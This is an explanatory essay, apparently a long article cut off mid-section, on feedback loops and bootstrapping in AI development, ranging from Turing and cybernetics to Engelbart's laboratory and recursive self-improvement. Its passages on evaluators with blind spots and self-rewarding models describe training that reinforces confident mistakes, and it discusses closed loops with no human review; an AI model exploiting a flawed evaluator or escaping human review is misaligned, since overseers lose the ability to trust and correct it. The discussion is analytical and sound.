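# Bootstrapping and feedback loops in AI development: what happens when machines, not people, close the loop

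## What does it mean to close a development loop with a machine?

Engineers develop artificial intelligence by building a system, testing it, judging the results, changing the system, and repeating the process. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of the judging and changing. Programs now do a growing share of both, and many writers over the years have argued that progress will speed up, perhaps without limit, as programs take over the rest.

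The wish to hand some of this work to the machine is about as old as the field, and it began with a labour estimate. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked what it would take to program a computer to do well at his imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers alone. He would be surprised, he wrote, if the game needed more than 10^9 binary digits of storage, a billion ones and zeros. He was then producing about a thousand digits of program a day. If programmers must write every digit by hand, the sum runs like this:

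10^9 digits ÷ 1,000 digits a day = 1,000,000 days of work

1,000,000 days ÷ 60 programmers ≈ 16,700 days each, or about 46 years without a day off

Turing estimated that about sixty workers would need fifty years to program a machine to play the imitation game, if they discarded nothing. This estimate deserves little weight, because he guessed that the machine would need a billion binary digits of storage and assumed that people would fill all of it by hand. His alternative, to build a simpler machine and teach it, has held up better.

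Turing proposed writing a much smaller program, a "child machine", and teaching it the rest. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because a person who traces a weakness to its cause can often think of a fix, while evolution relies on random mutations.

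Turing's proposal removes most of the programming by hand, but it still needs people. An experimenter decides which child machine is better, and a teacher educates it, which Turing assumed would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He also noted that when a teacher uses only rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of them given. But he described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy "the teacher (or some other criterion)", which allows for a substitute. If a program can supply that other criterion, a human teacher is no longer needed.

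### The loop and its evaluator

A development loop is the repeated cycle of building a system, testing it, judging the result and changing the system. Testing and judging are separate steps. After a translation program has been tested on a thousand sentences, for example, someone or something must still decide which translations are good. Whatever decides is the evaluator. It may be a person, a set of automatic tests, the rules of a game, a proof checker (a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof) or another AI system. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better".

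Closing a development loop means using the judgment of a result to guide the next change, and either a person or a machine can do this. The loop stays open if nobody uses the judgment, as when a firm tests its product, files the report and ships the same product again. Chen and colleagues use "closed loop" more strictly, for systems that generate, check and apply their own changes with no human review. They say a human is "in" the loop when a person reviews each change, and "on" the loop when an automatic signal provides the judgment while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. Nearly all the work they surveyed has a human on the loop.

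Closing a loop does not by itself speed anything up, because feedback can either reduce a change or enlarge it. Negative feedback steadies a system by reducing deviations, as when a thermostat switches the heating on if the room is too cold and off once it is warm enough. Positive feedback enlarges a change, as when a microphone too near its own loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound and sends it round again, louder each time, until the amplifier reaches its limit. Turing made a similar comparison with an atomic pile. The disturbance from one incoming neutron dies away in a pile below a critical size, but keeps growing in one that is large enough. He asked whether a machine's response to an idea could be made to grow in the same way.

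Ordinary debugging is mostly negative feedback. The programmer finds errors, removes them, and stops when all the tests pass. Feedback is positive only when an improvement makes the next one easier. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator and settles down, from open-ended improvement, which also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement and has no fixed anchor.

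### What a faster evaluator gains, and what a wrong one does

In current AI, developers are usually building a model, which is a large set of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts the numbers in small steps to bring the outputs closer to what the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, an evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, much as Turing's rewards were meant to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare models. An agent is a model that runs in a small loop of its own, with tools. It checks the state of its task, takes an action such as running code, checks the result, and repeats until it reaches a stopping point.

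Suppose a model writes short programs, and at first one in 1,000 is correct. A person who can check 60 an hour finds a correct one about every 17 hours. An evaluating program that checks 60,000 an hour finds 60 correct ones every hour. The person would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, to find that many. Suppose also that each round of training makes passing programs ten times as common. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, the share of correct programs rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100 after the first round, one in ten after the second, and nearly all after the third.

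Automating the judging speeds up the whole loop less than it speeds up the judging itself. If each round also takes five hours to generate the 60,000 outputs and five hours to retrain the model, a round lasts 1,010 hours with a person judging and 11 hours with the program. An evaluator that is 1,000 times faster therefore makes the loop about 92 times faster. Making the evaluator another ten times faster would save less than an hour per round, because generation and training are now the bottleneck, the slowest necessary steps, which limit the loop's speed however fast the other steps run.

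Suppose 60 of the first 60,000 outputs are right, as before, but the evaluating program has a blind spot and also passes 600 wrong ones. Training makes both kinds ten times as common, so the next batch has 600 right outputs and 6,000 wrong ones that pass. By the program's measure, the model has improved tenfold, because the pass rate has risen from 1.1 percent to 11 percent. Right outputs did become ten times as common, but wrong ones still outnumber them ten to one among those that pass. Another round takes the pass rate to nearly 100 percent, with ten in eleven outputs wrong. Improvement then stops because the evaluator detects nothing left to correct. A person who spent an hour reading 60 of the passed outputs after the first round would have found about 55 wrong ones.

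The numbers are invented, but Chen and colleagues describe the same mechanism in models that reward themselves. When the reward depends on the model's own confidence, it favours confident mistakes, and training then reinforces the errors the model is most confident in. This build-up of errors when a system learns from its own unchecked output is called drift, and it happens faster in a faster loop.

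### Three things called bootstrapping

Bootstrapping means using a process's output to improve the process. The term covers at least three practices, which give quite different reasons to expect progress to speed up.

Programmers use "bootstrapping" to describe writing a compiler in the language it translates, as a group at MIT did with Lisp in the early 1960s. A compiler translates a program from the language people write into instructions the machine can run. Some other translator produces the first working copy, and from then on the compiler can compile itself. The loop soon reaches a fixed point, where recompiling the same source gives the same result, and the compiler doesn't improve further until somebody edits the source.

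In a laboratory, bootstrapping means that people use the tools they have just built to build the next ones, the strategy Douglas Engelbart adopted for his computing group in the 1960s. People still do the thinking, but the tools save them time. A better text editor, for example, helps its makers write the next editor, though how much it helps has to be measured.

A learner bootstraps when it trains on its own guesses. Chen and colleagues trace one current family of methods to STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer, trains on those, and repeats. Of the three practices, bootstrapping comes closest to a machine teaching itself, and it carries the most risk of drift. Checking attempts against known answers limits that drift, but it still lets through attempts that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

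### What the loop improves

A claim that an AI system "improves itself" may mean that it improves an answer, a model, a tool or the research process. These differ in how much else benefits from the improvement.

When a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it, only that answer improves. Training changes the model's weights, so the gain carries over to every later use. Work on a tool improves something around the model, such as the software that connects it to other programs, a stored set of instructions, a compiler or the evaluator. A good tool benefits everyone who uses it. On one benchmark that Chen and colleagues cite, human-written instructions raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions written by language models gave no measurable gain.

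The research process is how people or machines choose questions, design experiments and learn from the results. Improving it can help with every later model, but better models do not automatically improve it. Chen and colleagues describe a problem identified in industry that they call "scientific amnesia", in which a company trains a model repeatedly and the model keeps what it has learned, but no knowledge accumulates about how to run the next round of training.

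Positive feedback requires that a gain in one round help with the next round of improvement. A better answer to a crossword clue does nothing for the next model, and a model that plays better chess may be no better at designing chess programs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the requirement that recursive self-improvement expand a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which shares its main title with the survey by Chen and colleagues, holds that repeated optimization is not enough to establish recursive self-improvement. Wen finds systems that, in limited settings, get better at producing their own later updates, but none whose self-improvement reliably accelerates.

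### Four claims that travel together

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass every human intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute that certainty. They argue that writers often treat full automation as if it guaranteed runaway progress, when diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent it. There are four separate claims here, and each needs its own evidence.

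Research automation means handing AI research and development tasks over to AI systems. It does not necessarily change the pace of progress. If a laboratory replaced 1,000 researchers with systems that did the same work at the same speed and price, automation would be complete, but progress would continue at the same pace.

Acceleration means faster progress, whatever the cause, and it can come well before full automation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, while human researchers remained in control. Outsiders cannot fully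 check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger claim. It means that progress keeps speeding up even if the number of people, the computing power and every other outside input stop growing. A company that buys more computers every year can accelerate for a long time without meeting that condition. Rough calculations by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI's feedback loops are not yet strong enough to meet it, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

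An intelligence explosion is the most dramatic of the four, and experts disagree on how to define it. Cunningham and colleagues use the mathematician's definition, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. If AI packed five years of progress into six months and then stalled, that would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition but not by Cunningham and colleagues'. Anyone checking whether a forecast of an intelligence explosion came true therefore needs to know which definition it used.

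"Recursive self-improvement" overlaps with all four without matching any of them neatly. At its core it means AI improving AI, with each improved system doing part of the next improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term broadly enough to include gains that quickly fizzle out, whereas the Indian Express reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), asks what the "self" refers to. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives "self" a purely structural meaning, a process that acts on itself. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the thing that improves can be a whole arrangement of agents, people, evaluators and computers, with no single program rewriting its own code. This last reading fits how laboratories work, but it makes claims of recursive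 self-improvement harder to test, because AI can take on a growing share of the work without any gain in one cycle adding to the capacity for the next.

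## What does feedback do in living things and brains, and how far does the comparison hold?

Computing took much of its vocabulary of feedback from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Cybernetics began early in the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to help aim guns by predicting where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the present state and a desired one.

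Wiener and Bigelow worked the idea out with a physiologist, Arturo Rosenblueth. Their 1943 paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used "teleological", an old philosophical word for goal-directed, for behaviour controlled by the remaining error, or the distance left to the goal. A homing torpedo qualifies because its distance from the target steers its next movement, whereas a clock doesn't because its hands have no final position to reach. A frog's strike at a fly has a goal but no feedback, since the strike is over before a signal from the eye could reach the muscles and change it.

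People use the same kind of correction to reach for things. In Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), a person decides to pick up a pencil, usually without knowing which muscles to use, and the nervous system keeps reducing the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up. Wiener described two patients in whom this process goes wrong. One has syphilitic damage to the spinal cord, so he gets no feedback from his legs about their position. He has to watch them as he walks, and he falls over if blindfolded. The other gets this feedback, but an injury to his cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, makes his corrections out of proportion. When he reaches for a cigarette, his hand swings past it, then too far back, and continues to swing.

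Wiener and Bigelow had expected a condition like the second patient's before they knew of one. Engineers knew that an overactive steering engine could swing a ship's rudder from side to side, so they asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made a patient's hand swing in the same way. He immediately named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. This match is decent evidence for the comparison, though later physiology has complicated it. The review *Tremor and Clonus* distinguishes tremors that come from the mechanics of the limb, from reflex loops and from rhythms within the nervous system. Later experiments found that cerebellar tremor depends on signals from the limb and not on sight of it.

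### A correction that arrives late

Every feedback loop takes some time to go round, which *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* calls its natural period. A short calculation shows why the delay matters. Let x be the error, let t count the steps, and let k be the strength of the correction. Suppose the system always corrects for the error it had one step ago:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

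The table starts with an error of 10 at each of the first two steps. The last column also uses the strong correction, but applies it to the current error.

| Step | k = 0.5, one step late | k = 1.2, one step late | k = 1.2, on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | −14 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −2.5 | −11.6 | −0.08 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 5.2 | 0.02 |
| 6 | −1.25 | 19.1 | 0 |
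| 7 | 0 | 12.9 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.63 | −10.1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.63 | −25.5 | 0 |

With a correction strength of k = 0.5, the error overshoots a little and dies out. With k = 1.2, it swings ever wider. Each correction opposes the last measured error, but by the time it takes effect, the error has often changed sign and the correction makes it worse. The same correction strength works very well when the measurement is up to date.

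The boundary between swings that die out and swings that grow is at k = 1. Substituting x(t) = r^t turns the equation into r² − r + k = 0. When k is above 1/4, the two roots are complex numbers of size √k, so on average each step multiplies the swing by √k. This factor is about 0.71 for k = 0.5 and about 1.10 for k = 1.2. Wiener also found a limit of 1 for a loop containing a pure delay, though he arranged his loop differently.

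A laboratory has the same problem if it makes large changes to its next model based on tests of the model before last. It can reduce the problem by making smaller changes or getting test results sooner, so faster evaluation is worth having even if it never makes progress accelerate.

### Positive feedback and what ends it

The nerve impulse is the standard example of positive feedback in the body. At rest, the inside of a nerve fibre is about 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) below the outside. The fibre's membrane contains channels that open when the voltage rises and let in sodium ions, which carry positive charge. After a small rise in voltage, the extra charge leaks out. But if the voltage rises by roughly 15 millivolts, sodium comes in faster than charge can leak out. The voltage then rises further, opening more channels and letting in more sodium. Within about a millisecond, the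 inside is about 40 millivolts above the outside.

The rise in voltage stops because the inflow of sodium weakens as the inside becomes more positive, and the sodium channels close by themselves shortly after opening. Slower channels let positively charged potassium out, which brings the voltage back down. The fibre then cannot fire again for about a millisecond, which is why Rosenblueth and his co-authors put the limit for the fastest fibres at about a thousand impulses a second.

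Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out this mechanism in squid nerve and published it in 1952. It is a runaway process, and a useful one, because each stretch of the fibre sets off the next and the signal travels without fading. But every impulse reaches about the same height and does nothing to make the next one larger, so the loop amplifies a signal without improving anything.

Other positive loops do leave something behind for the next round to build on. Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, complained that cybernetics had focused almost entirely on loops that counteract a deviation and neglected those that amplify one. His main example is a city that grows on a uniform plain. One farmer happens to settle at a spot, and others follow. Somebody opens a tool shop, which becomes a meeting place, and a food stand opens next to it. The village makes it easier to sell crops, so more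 farms appear around it, and they support more industry. A historian would find no feature of the landscape that explains the city's location. Maruyama attributes the city to the loop, and only the "initial kick" to the first farmer.

Maruyama also gave a rule for telling the two kinds of loop apart by counting negative links, those in which more of one thing means less of the next. A loop with an even number of negative links amplifies change, and one with an odd number counteracts it. In his city example, more people bring modernization, which draws in migrants and so increases the population. This loop has no negative links, so it amplifies change. More people also produce more garbage, which leads to more bacteria and more disease, and disease reduces the population. That loop has one negative link, so it counteracts change.

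Whether the city grows then depends on the strength of each loop, which the counting rule does not show. These strengths can also change over time. Maruyama points out that capital allows more investment, which produces more capital, until taxes on the growing profit slow the growth and it levels off. So drawing arrows from better AI to better AI research and back again is not enough, and somebody also has to measure how strong each effect is.

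### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

A learner needs information as well as correction, and it may matter whether the learner gathers that information itself. According to the teaching summary *Hard-to-Find Classics 10*, earlier studies had shown that restricting what newborn animals see affects their spatial perception and coordination. In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether seeing is enough for these abilities to develop.

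The experiment used ten pairs of kittens. Eight pairs lived in the dark until one kitten in each pair was strong enough to pull the other, at about eight to twelve weeks old. The other two pairs had some earlier experience of light, but in holders that kept them from walking. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a small carousel with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness while the other rode in a gondola, connected by bars and chains so that it moved as the walking kitten moved. If the walking kitten turned left, so did the rider, and both saw much the same stripes go by.

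Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens could use their eyes to guide their movements. When lowered towards a surface, a normal kitten stretches out its paws to meet it. The kittens that had walked came to do this, but the kittens that had been carried did not. On the "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop visible on one side and a deep one on the other, the walkers stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve trials. The riders chose each side about equally often. But after two days of freedom in a lit room, the riders from the eight dark-reared pairs performed normally.

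Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to connect changes in what it sees with its own movements. A walking kitten can learn that a step forward makes the stripes look bigger, while the kitten that rides sees the same changes without knowing what caused them. Wiener had already described drivers doing something similar on icy roads. They give the steering wheel a series of small, quick turns to find out how slippery the surface is before they need to know.

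The experiment does not settle whether self-movement is what matters, because a kitten that can do nothing about what it sees may just stop looking. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that dark-reared kittens that could not walk about still learned to avoid the deep side if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars. This suggests that attention may explain some of the effect that Held and Hein attributed to movement. Hein's later research also distinguished between kinds of movement. Hein reported in *Report of Progress and Proposed Studies* that kittens cannot develop visually guided reaching before visually guided walking, and eye movements may have to come before either.

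The experiment suggests that two learners can receive almost the same data but learn different amounts from it, depending on what they were doing at the time. This is some reason to expect a system that runs its own experiments to learn things it could not learn from a recording of someone else's. It is not evidence that such a system would learn faster and faster.

### One guess correcting another

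An animal that explores also needs a way to tell whether things went well. Recordings of single brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, helped explain how animals do this. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared these recordings with an equation from machine learning.

In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then received a drop of juice. At first most of the dopamine cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training they fired when the light came on, and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to come, their firing fell below its normal rate at the moment it was due. The cells seemed to report the difference between the reward and the prediction, which researchers call the reward prediction error:

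δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived. V(now) is the total future reward the animal was predicting, and V(next) is its prediction one step later. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If the juice is worth 1, and γ is set to 1 to keep the sums simple, the equation gives:

- before training, when juice arrives: δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1
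- after training, when the light comes on: δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1
- after training, when juice arrives: δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0
- after training, when the juice fails to arrive: δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1

These match the burst at the juice, the burst at the light, the lack of response to expected juice, and the dip.

The equation also describes a learner that bootstraps, because V(next) is itself a guess. Suppose a light comes before a tone, the tone comes before juice, and each prediction moves halfway towards its target on each trial. On the first trial, the juice raises the tone's value from 0 to 0.5, while the light's value stays at 0. On the second trial, the light's value rises to 0.25 as soon as the tone sounds, before any juice has arrived. The animal doesn't have to wait until the trial ends to work out which earlier predictions to correct. Programs that learn to play board games have used the same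 error for the same reason.

But predictions can agree with each other and still be wrong. If the light and the tone both have a value of 5, the error between them is 0 + 5 − 5 = 0. The mistake shows up only when the juice arrives and is worth 1. Without real rewards to correct the chain of predictions, this kind of learning has no protection against drift.

The match between the equation and the cells is impressive, but less surprising given that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the method in the early 1980s partly from data on how animals learn. Schultz and colleagues also had to assume that the brain keeps a separate signal for each moment after the light comes on, and they admitted that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over such periods.

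### Ashby's homeostat and the amplifier

In the late 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat to find out how little machinery a system needs in order to adapt. It had four linked electrical units, each with a needle that was meant to stay near the middle of its range. Each unit's output affected the others, and this ordinary feedback usually corrected small disturbances. But if a needle stayed too far from the centre, a switch in that unit moved to another of its 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random. The switches kept moving until the needles settled. The four units allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations of settings, so the machine could become stable again even after somebody had reversed one of its connections.

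In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby argued that a nervous system could adapt in a similar way, because its encounters with the world leave traces that tend to make its later behaviour more suitable. According to the commentary in Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), he thought everything new in the homeostat's behaviour came from the random changes at the upper level. He did not claim that it had any inner drive to organize itself. Ashby had decided what counted as stable, and no setting of the switches could alter that.

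His next proposal was more ambitious. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) started from the steam engine. People gained mechanical strength by learning to use a little power at the controls to direct much more power from elsewhere, rather than by breeding stronger workers. Ashby thought something similar could be done for intelligence if solving a problem means selecting the right answer from many possible ones. Possible answers are easy to produce because any random sequence will contain all the answers if it is long enough, as TIME's *Science* report on the idea quoted him. A person would supply the standard for a good answer, and the machine would do the selecting.

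The whole difficulty is in selecting the right answer. Suppose the answer is one particular ten-letter word. There are 26¹⁰ strings of ten letters, or about 141 trillion, and a machine that checks a million a second would need about four and a half years to go through them. If the evaluator can also confirm each letter separately, the machine needs at most 260 attempts. The generator is no better in the second case, so all the gain comes from a more informative evaluator. In *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby held that people and computers alike can select better than chance only as a result of information they have received and processed. An amplifier of this kind can try far more possibilities than its designer would have the patience to check, but it still needs a source of information.

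### Where the comparison breaks down

The loops in these examples are useful, but most of them have an end state or a ceiling. *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, by Yin, even describes organisms as collections of negative feedback systems that control what they perceive. Wiener describes the body in a similar way, noting that a change of half a degree Celsius in body temperature is generally a sign of illness and that a permanent change of five degrees is scarcely compatible with life. Healthy animals provide little evidence that feedback leads to runaway improvement.

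Brains improve with practice, and this is a better comparison for AI, but the improvement happens within a design that the brain does not choose. In the dopamine model, experience changes the strengths of the predictions, while the equation that changes them stays the same. Injury and training can reorganize a brain to some extent, but no animal can design a new layout for its own cortex, test it on a copy and keep the better version. Engineers do all of that with AI systems, and in principle an AI system could do it too. Because of this difference, the impressive learning of brains and the lack of runaway brains are both weak evidence about whether machines could run away.

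Machines also work faster than nerves. Rosenblueth and his co-authors noted that the machines of 1943 could already run at a million cycles a second or more, a thousand times the rate of the fastest nerve fibres. Wiener concluded in 1948 that people slowed down a fast computation and that designers should keep them out of the middle of it as far as possible. By 1960, though, he was warning about what that speed might do.

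Animals and engineered systems also get their evaluators from different sources. Nobody had to teach the monkeys to like juice, because evolution had already produced animals that find food rewarding. Those with unhelpful tastes died out over a very long time. Schultz and colleagues write that "design goals" determine the equivalent of rewards in engineered systems, and a designer may have set those goals only recently.

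Evolved evaluators can fail when conditions change. Rats with an electrode in certain parts of the brain will press a bar to stimulate it, and often prefer this to food and sex. Maruyama mentions a wading bird, the oystercatcher, that will leave its own egg and try to sit on an artificial one as large as its body. Large size was presumably a good sign in an egg before experimenters made artificial ones. If a standard that evolution tested over many generations can fail this easily, there is good reason to be suspicious of one that a laboratory has just invented.

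### The reply from evolution and culture

Those who expect AI to accelerate can answer much of this well by saying that a single animal is the wrong comparison. Evolution and human culture have no set point to return to, as body temperature has, and both compounded. Maruyama made this case in 1963. Moths with better camouflage survive more often, which favours predators with better eyesight, which favours still better camouflage. People go further and create the environment that then shapes them. He suggested measuring a person's fitness by the tools that person can mobilize. This is close to saying that improvement moved out of the body and into things people can pass on, which did not require brains to redesign themselves.

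I think this reply refutes the claim that living things show only self-limiting feedback. It gives weaker support to the claim that machine loops will run away, because Maruyama's examples hold only under certain conditions.

He thought evolution goes fastest when several separate populations change at a moderate rate and occasionally exchange members. If mutations come too quickly for the size of the population, a species may die out or get stuck with whatever trait it happened to amplify first. He thought human cultures also progress best when they are separate enough to differ but have enough contact to borrow from one another.

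Maruyama also applied this to machines. A machine that invents by trial and error alone would be flexible but inefficient, because it has no direction. Amplifying only its first idea would make it efficient, but it would pursue that idea even if it was bad. He proposed combining randomness and amplification with a counteracting process that keeps returning the machine to the relevant idea, but left the design of such a machine to future work.

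Human population growth shows how long compounding can last and how it can end. For most of history, more people meant more farmers and inventors, who made it possible to feed still more people. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster, whose later essays appear in *Understanding Understanding* (2003), and two colleagues fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates. Because the growth rate had been rising with the population, their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The world's population is now a little over eight billion, and its growth rate has fallen from a peak of about 2 percent a year in the 1960s to below 1 percent, largely because people began to have fewer children.

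## Did the first computing laboratories speed up by building with their own tools?

Human culture compounds partly because people pass on their tools, and a computer is a tool people can use to build better tools. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, tried to produce this compounding deliberately in one laboratory, and set out his plan in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). He argued that people solve hard problems with the help of artifacts, language, methods and training, and that an engineer could redesign all four together around a computer. He saw no reason not to expect gains comparable to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

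Engelbart wanted to start with computer programmers. A programmer can work alone, and anyone can check a program by seeing whether it runs, which is also why programming suits today's coding agents. The last of his nine reasons, and the most important to him, was that his researchers would be writing programs themselves, so any tool that helped programmers would speed up the research that had produced it. He called this feature "regenerative" and described it as positive feedback.

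He proposed assigning a group of four to six people to develop whatever made them better at their own job. They would make quick, rough improvements first, because these would help with the harder ones and because the group, once more capable, might find its early ideas obsolete anyway.

Engelbart had earlier recommended controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records. By 1962 he had changed his mind. He still wanted to know when the group had improved and which of two innovations was worth more, but he thought real progress would be obvious without sophisticated measurement. If nobody could see clear gains after a year or so, he thought the group should use more scientific methods. This was a sensible way to get a small team started, but it is a large part of why nobody can now say how much faster the team became.

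### Improving how one improves

Engelbart later sorted an organisation's work into three levels, described in *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (Engelbart, 1992). A is ordinary work, such as building an aeroplane. B improves how people do A, for example by giving designers a better way to track faults. C improves how people do B, perhaps by finding a quicker way to test new tools on a small group before everyone gets them. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement* describes C as barely noticeable in most organisations.

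In Engelbart's account, money spent on A buys a single boost, money spent on B raises the rate of improvement, and money spent on C raises the rate at which that rate can increase. He called the last two "single and double compounding". The arithmetic is less generous. Let A₀ be the starting capability, B₀ the starting rate of improvement, and C a steady yearly increase in that rate. After t years:

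A(t) = A₀ + B₀t + ½Ct²

The table starts from a capability of 100 and an improvement rate of 10 points a year. In the third column, the rate rises by 2 points each year. The last column shows compounding, in which each year's gain is a tenth of the capability the organisation has already reached.

| Year | B only | B and C | 10 percent compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 300 | 259 |
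| 20 | 300 | 700 | 673 |
| 30 | 400 | 1,300 | 1,745 |

Steady work at level C makes capability grow at an increasing rate, but compounding growth eventually overtakes it. Growth compounds only if greater capability speeds up the work of improvement. Engelbart allowed for this by having the people at levels B and C use their own products, though the strength of that feedback would depend on the laboratory.

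### What Engelbart's laboratory built

Engelbart's group, which became the Augmentation Research Center, built a program called the On-Line System (NLS). Its users wrote, edited and linked documents on a screen, using a mouse with one hand and a five-finger keyset with the other. On 9 December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated it to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco.

The team did find faults by using NLS, and then fixed them. By 1969 it had grown to about 30 people, according to Bardini and Friedewald's *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (2002). Engelbart's student David Evans complained in his dissertation that NLS was only a "highly developed monologue support system" that did nothing to help people work together. The team added mail and a permanent shared archive called the Journal, which took in more than 30,000 entries in five years, or about 16 a day. This is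 good evidence that the staff used their own tools heavily, but it doesn't show that each improvement took less time than the one before.

### Why the laboratory declined

In 1967 Engelbart volunteered his laboratory to run the information centre for the ARPANET, a computer network that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was about to build. He hoped the network's users would become the next group to use NLS. But most of them wanted a library and a telephone hotline, and simpler mail programs from elsewhere were good enough for them. Richard Watson, one of the laboratory's managers, admitted in an October 1973 memo quoted by Bardini and Friedewald that the staff had often seen the network's needs "in NLS terms" and so had sometimes missed the real ones. Outside users also needed a stable system, but the laboratory kept changing NLS as part of its research.

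This weakness was in the loop itself, because builders who judge a tool by using it get quick and honest feedback, but only about how it works for people like themselves. The rough scaffolding Engelbart had recommended in 1962 also caused trouble. Staff complained at a February 1972 meeting that the laboratory threw together makeshift systems for urgent needs and then never redesigned them.

Several of the people who built NLS left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). In January 1972 Engelbart divided the whole staff into four discussion groups and required them to spend at least two hours a week examining their own development and the laboratory's. In his later terms, this was a C activity, an attempt to improve how the group improved. The groups complained that goals were unclear and that Engelbart went off to develop ideas alone. A consultant reported that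 personal values clashed and that relations with Engelbart dominated the group to an unusual degree. Some of the staff then took Erhard Seminars Training, a commercial self-awareness course, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee.

Bardini and Friedewald see this episode as the beginning of the collapse. They document the complaints with memos written at the time. Their description of the seminars' effects relies mostly on a thinly disguised fictional account that Jacques Vallée published ten years later, which they interpret using a theory of scapegoating. The memos deserve much more weight. ARPA stopped funding the project in 1974, and SRI sold it to Tymshare, a computer-services company, in 1977.

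Alan Kay, a leading researcher at PARC, blamed the difficulty of learning Engelbart's tool. Engelbart "was trying to make a violin", he said, and most people don't want to learn the violin. Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) accepts this for the mass market, where ease of use matters most. Kay's explanation also fits what happened at PARC, where designers kept the mouse and dropped much of what took long practice. But it can't explain the trouble inside Engelbart's laboratory, because the staff there already knew how to use the tool.

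Engelbart later complained that AI and office automation had pushed his programme aside. People expected AI to do the thinking and office automation to make clerical work cheaper, so there was little interest in training people to think better with machines. He was probably partly right, but he was looking back after losing his funding. In January 1972 Watson already reported that other network researchers regarded the laboratory as "somewhat of a joke". ARPA was also pressing its AI laboratories for practical results in those years, so they did not simply benefit at his expense.

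### How a compiler compiled itself

The AI laboratories also had tools that were used to build themselves, and the Lisp compiler is the clearest case because every step is visible. John McCarthy designed the Lisp programming language at MIT in the late 1950s. At first, most Lisp programs ran through an interpreter, a program that reads each expression and carries it out, working out its meaning again every time. A compiler translates the program once, before it runs.

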